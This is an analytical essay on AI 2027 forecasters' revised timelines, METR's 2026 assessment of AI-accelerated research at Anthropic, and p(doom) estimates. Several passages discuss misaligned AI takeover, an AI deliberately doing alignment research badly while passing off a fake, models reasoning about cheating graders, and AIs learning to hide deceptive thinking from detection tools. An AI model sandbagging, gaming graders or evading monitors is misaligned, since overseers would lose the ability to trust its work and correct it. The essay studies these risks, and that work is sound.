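These dates span less than two years, whereas changing one uncertain number in the time-horizon method could move the AC date by two decades. The uplift method is more stable because AC is only a few doublings away on almost any estimate. But it needs an estimate of today's uplift, and the evidence for this was poor.

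The low estimate came from a METR (2026) experiment that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered the result unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Kokotajlo used 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The high estimate came from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

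Thomas Kwa tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

Survey respondents are known to exaggerate. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, the median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen by only 1.4 to 2 times. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, criticising its size and framing.

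Kokotajlo argued in defence that a constant exaggeration would not affect the doubling time. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, an uplift of 4, so uplift minus 1 had doubled about 3.6 times, from 0.25 to 3. After correcting for an unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the authors estimated one doubling every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. METR's respondents put the rise in the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months.

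The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates for AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Their colleague Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

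On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free.

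METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's best scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

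This result depended on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the data from public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Outsiders could therefore have missed most of the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, while other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

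Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Mowshowitz inferred that the full case is stronger than the published one, which seems likely. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

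In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

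### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted material.

AI research mostly speeds up software, which accounts for only part of AI progress. If software normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the overall pace and AI's share of it, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

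Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so making researchers four times as fast, with the same chips for experiments, only doubles software progress. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in software, or between 4 and 9. Ideas also become harder to find, and Anthropic had been using them up faster for months, so Cotra put the labour uplift needed by the autumn of 2026 at about 10. She described this as each researcher doing ten days of work per calendar day, which is much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

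Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12 in informal polls, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate of 10. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

### From METR's estimate to SAR in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast. They estimated from METR's findings that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been at the historical rate without AI's contribution. Simple ways of combining METR's numbers give about the same figure. The AECI estimate of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, which gives 1.72. If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects instead, a doubling gives 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74.

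In AI 2027, AI-caused acceleration reaches this level about five months later. This comparison uses the scenario's actual pace of progress, which is lower than the uplift figures in its text. So real AI-caused acceleration was now ahead of the scenario, after lagging badly in February, though most other measures were still behind.

The result was also a failure for the AI Futures Model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. His median for SAR had been the end of 2028. Greenblatt was surprised too, as he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

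Lifland and colleagues looked for a new date in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | AI does not speed up progress any further |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Growth stays exponential, and staff answers are accurate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | AI does not speed up progress any further |
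| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 | See below |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of takeoff | During 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the feedback loop |
| Rerun the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The rest of the model is right |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. The fourth method starts from the observation that each additional point on the index had been multiplying uplift by a larger factor than the last. It gives December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if nearly all of the speed-up from AI came within the preceding year. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, so SAR would have to come before then.

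For the last method, the authors discarded every simulated history in which the acceleration in November 2026 did not match 1.7, and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. In the typical remaining history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the authors also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, SAR arrived later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November was less abrupt than the rise in most of the histories they had first kept.

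This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong. But Lifland and colleagues were keeping a set of outcomes that they had thought very unlikely in August. If the model had failed because it left something out, the histories they kept would match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons and could give the wrong date. They did consider changes to the model's structure as well as its settings, but they called that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

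The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start with data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or METR misjudged it, several of the dates would shift together. The method that extrapolates self-reported labour uplift gives the latest date, even though such reports are probably too high.

After weighing all this, every author forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their chances for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so some thought AI would probably not match top experts at virtually everything by then, even if it could do AI research without humans. Kokotajlo responded on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网.

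Lifland and colleagues said they had hurried to publish because the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The haste is a concern because they had taken months to find a bug in the April 2025 model. The simpler calculations offer some protection against another such mistake, but not against a problem with METR's estimate.

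### The case for a smaller change

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Later that month, he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that he and others had moved too far.

One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration but did not rule out experimental compute, the chips that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of these chips. Using a model by Greenblatt, he calculated that twice the usual experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave no extra help.

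He expected extra experimental compute to matter about as much as AI uplift, but his own figure, a factor of 1.24, supports a smaller claim. It accounts for a little under a third of a doubling, which would leave AI as the larger cause. However, it would account for almost two-thirds of an acceleration of 1.4, and METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer.

That lower estimate is probably the best public reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reported that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies might tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure would be misleading. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI-caused acceleration is only about 1.3, at the top of the range Greenblatt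 had expected.

Tadepalli also found the reported labour uplift hard to believe. He had used a sevenfold speed-up to explain most of the acceleration in his earlier analysis. He then calculated that a company with such a speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. The figure is consistent with research speed growing with the square root of the number of researchers, since a team 1/49 the size would then work a seventh as fast.

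OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He thought the true effect was somewhat larger.

Asking people what they would give up is better than asking how many times faster they feel. But the answers measure the advantage over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than over having no AI. They also come from a company other than Anthropic. The survey makes a figure of 12 look doubtful, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's true uplift is near 1.3.

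Google DeepMind's progress gave Tadepalli another reason for doubt. He and others had stopped counting it among the leading companies, partly because they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep pulling ahead with better internal models. In the autumn, DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks, while its published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI help were now decisive, a company with less of that help should have had trouble catching up. He acknowledged that DeepMind's unreleased models might still be behind.

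His objection to the forecast for TED-AI is stronger. METR studied how fast AI is automating AI research. Some people expect progress to slow once that research is automated, because learning other kinds of expert work requires data from outside AI companies. METR's report contains no evidence against this view, since it concerns well-specified tasks inside one company. Someone could therefore accept SAR in 2027 and still expect TED-AI much later.

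The report does provide some evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treated this as a separate question from when automation would arrive. He updated strongly towards earlier automation, because AI was speeding up research more than he had realised and was also improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which requires a software feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

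Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it arrived by the end of 2028. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one serious possibility. He also thought many of them were correcting an old mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, but outsiders had not believed them until METR confirmed it.

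### No substantial deliberate slowdown

The November forecasts apply only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The August forecasts were conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Like the April 2025 forecasts, both leave out the possibility that companies or governments will choose to wait.

Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they did not think companies were on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If companies continued at full speed and 2027 ended without such a system, that would count against their forecast, but its absence after a pause would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

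## What the authors have said about the probability of takeover

AI 2027's authors have published models and median dates for each milestone and revised them in public. They have been much less systematic about estimating the probability of AI takeover. Their takeover estimates come mostly from interviews and Alexander's blog, and refer to several different outcomes.

People in AI safety call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use it to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Some also count a permanent dictatorship run by humans with obedient AIs. People therefore differ on whether a misaligned takeover that left everyone alive would count as doom.

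| Date | Author | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Lifland | AI doom by 2100 | Expected to settle between 20% and 60% |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Doom, apparently including dictatorship | About 70% |
| April 2025 | Alexander | Doom, not including oligarchy | About 20% |
| April 2025 | Larsen, Lifland and Dean | Doom | Higher than Alexander's, according to Alexander |
| Early 2025, as Lifland recalled it | Many of the authors | A misaligned AI kills all humans | Close to 50% |
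| By June 2026 | Alexander | The first AIs that humans could not stop want to eliminate humanity | 20% |
| By June 2026 | Alexander | If they do not, something else permanently curtails humanity's potential | 30% |
| August 2026 (interview published) | Lifland | A misaligned AI kills all humans | Below 50% |

Both estimates for killing all humans assume that a misaligned AI already exists, so they are not estimates of the overall chance of extinction.

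### Kokotajlo's 70% and Alexander's 20%

The press widely reported in 2024 that Kokotajlo's p(doom) was 70%. He confirmed the figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, calling it "infamously high". Some lists of p(doom) estimates put his at 70–80% that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%.

Kokotajlo did not define doom in the interview, but he said his number was so high because many things had to go right at once. He thought the United States could not slow down and let China take the lead, because that would also be a terrible future, and it could not race at full speed, because it would lose control of its AIs. Even if it did enough alignment research without falling behind, the people in charge would still have to agree to share power and then spread it through the government. Otherwise the result would be a dictatorship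 or an oligarchy.

His 70% therefore seems to include futures in which a few people use obedient AIs to rule everyone else. If so, he thought a misaligned takeover was less likely than 70%, though he did not say how much less.

Alexander then put the chance of doom at about 20%, which he said was the lowest estimate on the team. He was not counting oligarchy, and he said the 80% of futures in which humanity survives included a lot of really bad things. Part of the 50-point gap between the two men's estimates therefore comes from a difference in definition. Alexander's 20% for doom is separate from the 20% chance he gave of events moving as fast as in the scenario.

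The rest of the gap is a disagreement, or at least a difference in confidence. In the scenario, training for success teaches the AI to seek power, and training for good behaviour only teaches it to hide this. Alexander thought the AI might instead learn from both kinds of training in roughly the right combination. He also expected the AIs to do much of the work on alignment, since even a misaligned AI would have reason to learn how to align its successor. The outcome would then depend on whether humans get a usable solution before they lose so much control that the AIs can hide it or give them a false one. He said he had no idea which would happen first, and that this left a large chance of things turning out all right.

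If he was right that his estimate was the lowest, Larsen, Lifland and Dean each put the probability of takeover above roughly 20% in April 2025. His remark does not show how far above, or what any of them thought after the timeline revisions.

Kokotajlo gave his 70% estimate when his median date for AGI was 2028. He has since moved that median later and then earlier again. Anyone who quotes 70% as his current view is assuming that none of the evidence behind those changes affected the estimate.

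### Alexander's breakdown in 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in *My AI Opinions*, which was online at Astral Codex Ten by June 2026. He defined the point of no return as the time after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He then estimated what the first AIs to pass that point would want.

If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage, he thought there was a 50% chance that these AIs would want to eliminate humanity. Given the safety work companies were actually doing, he put the chance at 20%, the same as his p(doom) a year earlier. If the AIs did not eliminate humanity, he saw a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential. This could happen if the AIs were partly misaligned or loyal to an abhorrent regime, or if a bioweapon or nuclear war came before superintelligence.

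Together these give

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44,

or a 44% chance of some kind of permanent catastrophe. This is a better figure to set beside Kokotajlo's 70% than Alexander's 20% is, although it comes from a later date and includes nuclear war, which Kokotajlo did not mention. Neither 20% nor 44% is quite Alexander's probability of a misaligned takeover. That lies somewhere between them, because partly misaligned AIs account for some of the additional 24 points and human beings account for the rest.

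His case for 20% rather than 50% rests on the possibility that an AI no smarter than the best human researchers could solve the alignment problem, since a company could run millions of copies of it for the equivalent of centuries of work. If such an AI arrives before any AI capable of passing the point of no return, it could solve the problem for humans in time.

Alexander gave two reasons why using AI to do alignment research might fail. It may be unusually hard to train an AI to do this research, because the work is partly philosophical and researchers cannot easily check the answers. A misaligned AI might also do the research badly on purpose. Alexander found the second danger less worrying than it sounds, because the AI would need good alignment research for its own use. It would have to do the work properly in secret while handing over a convincing fake. That is harder than just doing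 poor work, and he thought humans had a plausible chance of catching it.

His estimate differs by 20 percentage points depending on whether a company has a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, or a mediocre team that it rushes and treats as an afterthought.

He also gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger completely, his 20% estimate would fall to 0.6 × 20% = 12%. He left it at 20%, partly because he thought pauses were more likely in worlds where alignment was already going well, and partly because a pause mainly postpones the danger, perhaps for centuries, which doesn't lower p(doom). Before rounding, his estimate was a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% allowing for the possibility of one. He admitted that he might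 be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

Alexander's 20% thus stayed the same through the 2025 revisions, but this is little evidence of how a later date affects risk, because he said he had not changed his mind about timelines since AI 2027 either. His dates had always been later than Kokotajlo's, and he now sided with Lifland, giving a median of 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge work.

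### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Human extinction in 2030, which occurs in the race ending, is the best-known part of AI 2027, but the authors were divided about how likely it was. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%. Many of the authors had put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario, even assuming that everything before the extinction had happened.

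Lifland's main reason for thinking that an AI might spare humans after taking over was that keeping them alive would use very little of its resources. People might slow its industrial expansion slightly, but it could move them all somewhere out of the way, such as Antarctica. Caring about humans even a tiny amount might therefore be enough for it to keep them alive. He also mentioned acausal trade, a speculative idea in which an AI makes a kind of bargain with distant aliens it can never contact, by working out what they would want and what they would do in return. If some of those aliens cared about humans, the AI might have a reason to spare humans. He thought an AI could still decide that human bodies were a nuisance or a small risk, and perhaps kill people after scanning their brains.

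The probability of extinction through a misaligned takeover is the probability of the takeover multiplied by the probability that the AI then kills everyone. If those are 60% and 50%, for example, the result is 30%. Kokotajlo's 70% would be a 70% chance that everyone dies only if he thought that nearly every kind of doom would end that way.

Some readers missed the difference. Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is deeply pessimistic about aligning superintelligence. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he wrote that the authors predicted "a strong chance" that all humans would effectively be dead in six years. He agreed, and complained that other coverage had not led with this prediction.

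Harms's description fits some of the authors better than others. Lifland's median for AGI was then 2031, so he put the chance of AGI within six years at about 50% at most. Even if every AGI were misaligned and took over at once, a 50% chance that takeover killed everyone would make the total only about 25%. Alexander's estimate was 20% with no deadline, so his estimate for the next six years must have been lower. Kokotajlo, with his earlier dates and higher p(doom), comes closest to what Harms described. But Harms wrote "effectively", which may cover people who are alive but have no power.

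Lifland's overall estimate is less clear. In 2022, after AI had done much better on mathematics tests than he expected, he moved his median date for AGI to about 2050. He wrote that AI arriving sooner should also slightly raise his probability of AI doom by 2100, and guessed that he would end up somewhere between 20% and 60%. He had not finished working out his view, and the range is so wide that his estimate could change a lot in either direction and still fall within it.

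### Why there is no model behind these numbers

The team expected misalignment before they began writing. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to be open to changing their minds, but he described himself as generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. Their nearest thing to an estimate was the AI goals forecast.

The forecast dates had much more analysis supporting them than the estimates of takeover risk did. After METR's report in November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues could rerun their model and see how the date changed. A critic who thought a doubling time was wrong could replace it and run the model again. If a company discovered a better way to detect deception, no similar calculation would show whether Kokotajlo's 70% should fall to 65% or 40%.

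Lifland had worked on a very simple alignment model for the team's next scenario. In it, the probability of success depended on how well a company's leaders and alignment team made decisions, and on how much computing power the company spent on alignment relative to what it would spend if it went at full speed on capabilities. He doubted that this kind of framework was what forecasters mainly lacked. They could estimate how much a company spends on alignment, but they would still need to know how much safer the spending makes its AI.

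He sketched a more ambitious version in the interview. A forecaster would choose a training process that might produce AGI, list the goals that could plausibly come out of it, and estimate how strongly each safety measure favours some of those goals over others. Such measures include changing the training data, testing a model and training out the bad behaviour found, and choosing a safer method that slows the company down. The forecasting model would then simulate development step by step. At each step, the AI would have certain goals, tests might or might not reveal them, and people would decide what to do based on what they believed.

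Lifland thought such a model would be interesting but not very useful unless it had a good way to estimate the chance that an AI is misaligned at each step. Filan suggested looking for a trend in how much influence developers have over their systems' goals, which might be as regular as the trends in capabilities. Lifland agreed that this could help, but said he had not tried it because it seemed very hard.

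Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has also estimated the danger, at 10–20%. According to Axios, he also told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is making a wild guess. The authors' numbers still show how worried they are, and their reasons are worth reading. But the difference between 60% and 70% probably means very little when nobody can show how they would get from one to the other.

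### The reply that good and bad news "roughly cancels"

In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI. It did not include a similar history of their estimates of takeover risk, and a reader asked in the comments how p(doom) had changed over the same period.

The reply gave one person's view, not the team's. The writer said they tracked p(doom) less closely, and thought about it less, than timelines and takeoff speeds. They said that over the past few years governance news had been mostly bad and technical news had been good on average, which in their mind "roughly cancels out".

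On governance, the writer now expected the people building AGI to be more rushed and less competent than had seemed likely in 2022, with less room to make it safe. On the technical side, researchers had made steady progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The writer thought there was a decent chance of getting an honest automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human, that did not scheme against its developers, and hoped it could then solve the rest of the problem fast enough.

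This reply is the most direct public answer about whether the risk estimates moved, but its writer was comparing January 2026 with 2022, while the 2025 revisions raise the question of what changed after April 2025. Between 2022 and January 2026, Lifland's AGI median moved about fifteen years earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved at least a year and a half later. A risk estimate that stayed level over that period therefore does not show how much either author thought a delay would change the risk. The reply also gave no number, so it does not confirm 70% or any other figure.

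Kokotajlo had described similar good and bad news on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. Around 2015, he had expected companies to reach AGI by training AI to win at video games and then teaching it English. He thought this would have been terrifying, because the AI would have become good at pursuing goals before it understood what people wanted. Instead, companies built language models first, which gave the AI a broad understanding of the world before they tried to turn it into an agent.

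He had come to trust the companies less. Three years earlier, he had believed their assurances that they would slow down and turn to alignment research when the time came. By 2025, he expected a company with a lead of three to six months to carry on as before, because many people at the companies seemed to be planning to do so. He also worried that only about ten specialists at the leading company would work on the technical problem. He thought the chances would be substantially better with 100 to 500 specialists at different companies and nonprofits sharing their results.

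A second reader suggested that AI Futures Project wanted much the same action as MIRI but was less pessimistic about using automated researchers to solve alignment. MIRI sees a catch-22 in that plan because developers would need an aligned AI before they could trust one to do the work. The reply was that this was a reasonable summary of the difference.

### From dates to a call for a pause

By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had less hope for at least one version of that plan because they did not think companies were on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They wrote that humanity would be in an extremely bad position if a company used a misaligned one to build its successors. They added that China would probably be able to steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself.

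This is compatible with the January reply, though it sounds gloomier. The reply was about an alignment researcher of roughly human ability, a system that is easier to build and check than one that outperforms a team of the world's best researchers. The authors also gave probabilities for their new dates but not for these warnings about risk.

Their recommendations changed much more visibly than their risk estimates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo said the team was saving its policy opinions for later work. When the interviewer pressed them, he and Alexander talked mostly about openness, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies publish their arguments that a system is safe. By November 2026, the team was calling for a pause and an international agreement. This doesn't necessarily mean their p(doom) rose, because a person who has always put the danger at 50% has good reason to demand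 action sooner after learning that it may arrive next year.

Lifland and colleagues refer readers to *AI 2040*, the team's later scenario, for the agreement itself. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in an interview about *AI 2040* that *AI 2027* was a best guess at what would happen. *AI 2040* is instead built around an agreement the authors want, so a good outcome in it would not mean that they think one is likely.

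Kokotajlo has doubted that governments would act. In September 2025, when his AGI median was the end of 2029, he told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that international regulation could slow the race to build a robot economy, but that he did not expect any. Alexander was more hopeful and gave a 40% chance of a well-designed pause, though most of that depends on politics changing first. He gave only a 15% chance that talks would produce a good pause if the United States had decided to seek one when he wrote and had approached China. He expected the odds to improve if an AI disaster frightened people or a different administration took office.

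Alexander has also tried to estimate the dangers of waiting. He thought a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. He guessed that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, a 5% chance of doing so with nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of declining into oblivion as society became too complex to manage. Together, these come to about 14%, not far below his 20% for AI. He called the numbers fake but still thought a long pause was probably worth it, partly because it might make a dictatorship less likely. He thought a five-year pause was an easy decision.

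## How much a change of date should change the risk

The AI 2027 team has not published a calculation that turns an arrival date into a probability of takeover. Simple arithmetic still gives a rough idea of how much the revisions of 2025 and 2026 should have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. It requires an assumption about how much safer a later arrival would be, which is hard to judge.

### Adding up the risk

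A forecaster can divide the future into periods and make two estimates for each. One is the chance that AGI arrives in that period. The other is the conditional risk, the probability of misaligned takeover if it does. Multiplying the two for each period and adding up the results gives the total:

total risk = Σ (chance of arrival in a period × conditional risk for that period)

The conditional risk is zero if AGI never arrives, so anyone who thinks it might never arrive should slightly lower the figure for the last period.

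Here is an illustrative example, in which AGI means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Forecast | AGI by end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| January 2026 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| November 2026 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Published figures support the January row best. Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, which leaves half the probability for later years. His April 2025 median of 2028 means only that less than half the probability came before 2028 and more than half before 2031, so the exact shares in that row are assumptions consistent with those limits. The November row uses 50% for arrival before 2028 because that is the middle of the 35–65% range Lifland and colleagues gave for TED-AI that month. The split of the other half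 is an assumption. The November row also combines the views of several people, while the other two rows describe only Kokotajlo's.

The conditional risks are assumptions too. Both versions below start with an 80% risk for arrival by the end of 2027. In the gentle decline, the risk falls to 70% for arrival in 2028–2030 and 50% for arrival after that. In the steep decline, it falls to 50% and then 20% for the same periods.

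| Forecast | Total risk, gentle decline | Total risk, steep decline |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 67% | 51.5% |
| January 2026 | 62% | 41% |
| November 2026 | 71% | 59% |

For January 2026 and the gentle decline, for example, the sum is (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 0.70) + (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.62.

Lengthening the timelines in 2025 therefore lowers the total by 5 or 10.5 points, and shortening them in 2026 raises it by 9 or 18. The 2025 change is limited because the delay of two and a half years moved only 20 points of probability out of the earliest period, five to 2028–2030 and 15 to later years. With the gentle decline, each of the five lowers the total by 0.1 points and each of the 15 lowers it by 0.3, which adds up to 5. Even if arrival by 2027 made takeover certain and later arrival carried no risk, the total would have fallen by only 20 points.

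If the conditional risk is the same in every period, the total risk stays the same however far the dates move. A change of date should therefore change a forecaster's risk estimate only to the extent that they think timing affects the conditional risk.

The authors' disagreement in November affects the total almost as much as the revision did. If the chance of TED-AI is 35% before 2028, 35% in 2028–2030 and 30% later, the totals are 67.5% and 51.5%, almost the same as in April 2025. If the chances for those periods are 65%, 20% and 15%, the totals are 73.5% and 65%.

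### Takeover by a certain year and takeover at any time

A later AGI date lowers the chance of a takeover by a fixed year, unless the conditional risk rises enough to offset the delay. It may not change the chance that a takeover ever happens. The difference is easiest to see if the conditional risk stays at 60%, AGI eventually arrives, and any takeover follows immediately.

| Forecast | Takeover by end of 2030 | Takeover at any time |
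|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 39% | 60% |
| January 2026 | 30% | 60% |
| November 2026 | 48% | 60% |

Someone with these views would have had good reason to feel less rushed in January 2026, but no reason to think humanity's long-term prospects had improved. Newspapers that reported Kokotajlo had delayed his date for the destruction of humanity were describing a change like the one in the middle column.

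Takeover would come some time after AGI. Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse, including the arrival of a particular capability, the point of no return, a visible takeover and everyone's death. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thought it was unlikely but realistic that humanity would pass the point of no return that year. He also reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

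Alexander expects a much longer interval. On Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 25% chance that the point of no return would come less than three years after AGI, a 50% chance that it would come within ten years, and 75% within fifty. Applied to the November forecast, his numbers turn a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 into only about a 12% chance of passing that point by the end of 2030. The comparison is rough because he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work, a lower bar than TED-AI. But it shows that two people who agree about AGI in 2027 could still disagree widely about takeover by 2030.

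An estimate of the chance that a takeover ever happens counts a takeover in 2035 the same as one in 2028. Alexander notes that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". People alive today would probably value seven more years quite highly, but a forecaster who wants to count those years needs a separate measure.

### Why later arrival might be safer

The most obvious benefit of a later date is more time for alignment research. Alexander's 20-point gap between a very good alignment team and a rushed one gives a rough idea of how much this could reduce the risk. The gap is smaller than the 30-point drop in the gentle decline, but his overall estimate is only 20%, so the risk might be 10% with the very good team and 30% with the rushed one. That is a factor of three, compared with 1.6 in the gentle decline and 4 in the steep one. The gap also reflects the team's quality and computing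 power, so time alone must reduce the risk by less.

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours examples of how researchers could use extra years. AI models had already begun to write in their reasoning that they would cheat on a task because the grader checked only certain cases. AI 2027 had predicted this for perhaps 2026 or 2027, and he thought its early appearance might be good news because it gave researchers longer to study the problem. He also expected that by the time AI progress took off, researchers would have tools that could usually detect which topics an AI was thinking about.

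If developers punished an AI whenever one of those tools detected thoughts about deception, the AI would learn partly to stop thinking about deception and partly to think about it in ways the tool could not detect. Kokotajlo thought a tool that could withstand such training would be harder to build. Three more years might be enough to build one, but nobody knows how likely that is.

Governments could also use the time to make a deal on AI easier to enforce. Kokotajlo said that in probably a majority of the team's tabletop exercises, there was strong demand for a deal, but the United States and China each feared that the other would cheat. Enforcing a deal now, he said, would basically require them to shut down each other's data centres and send inspectors to check that the chips were cold. He wanted more research on devices that could show where chips are and whether they are training a new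 model or only running an existing one. Such devices could make a deal orders of magnitude cheaper to enforce and let the two governments ban dangerous training without giving up AI altogether.

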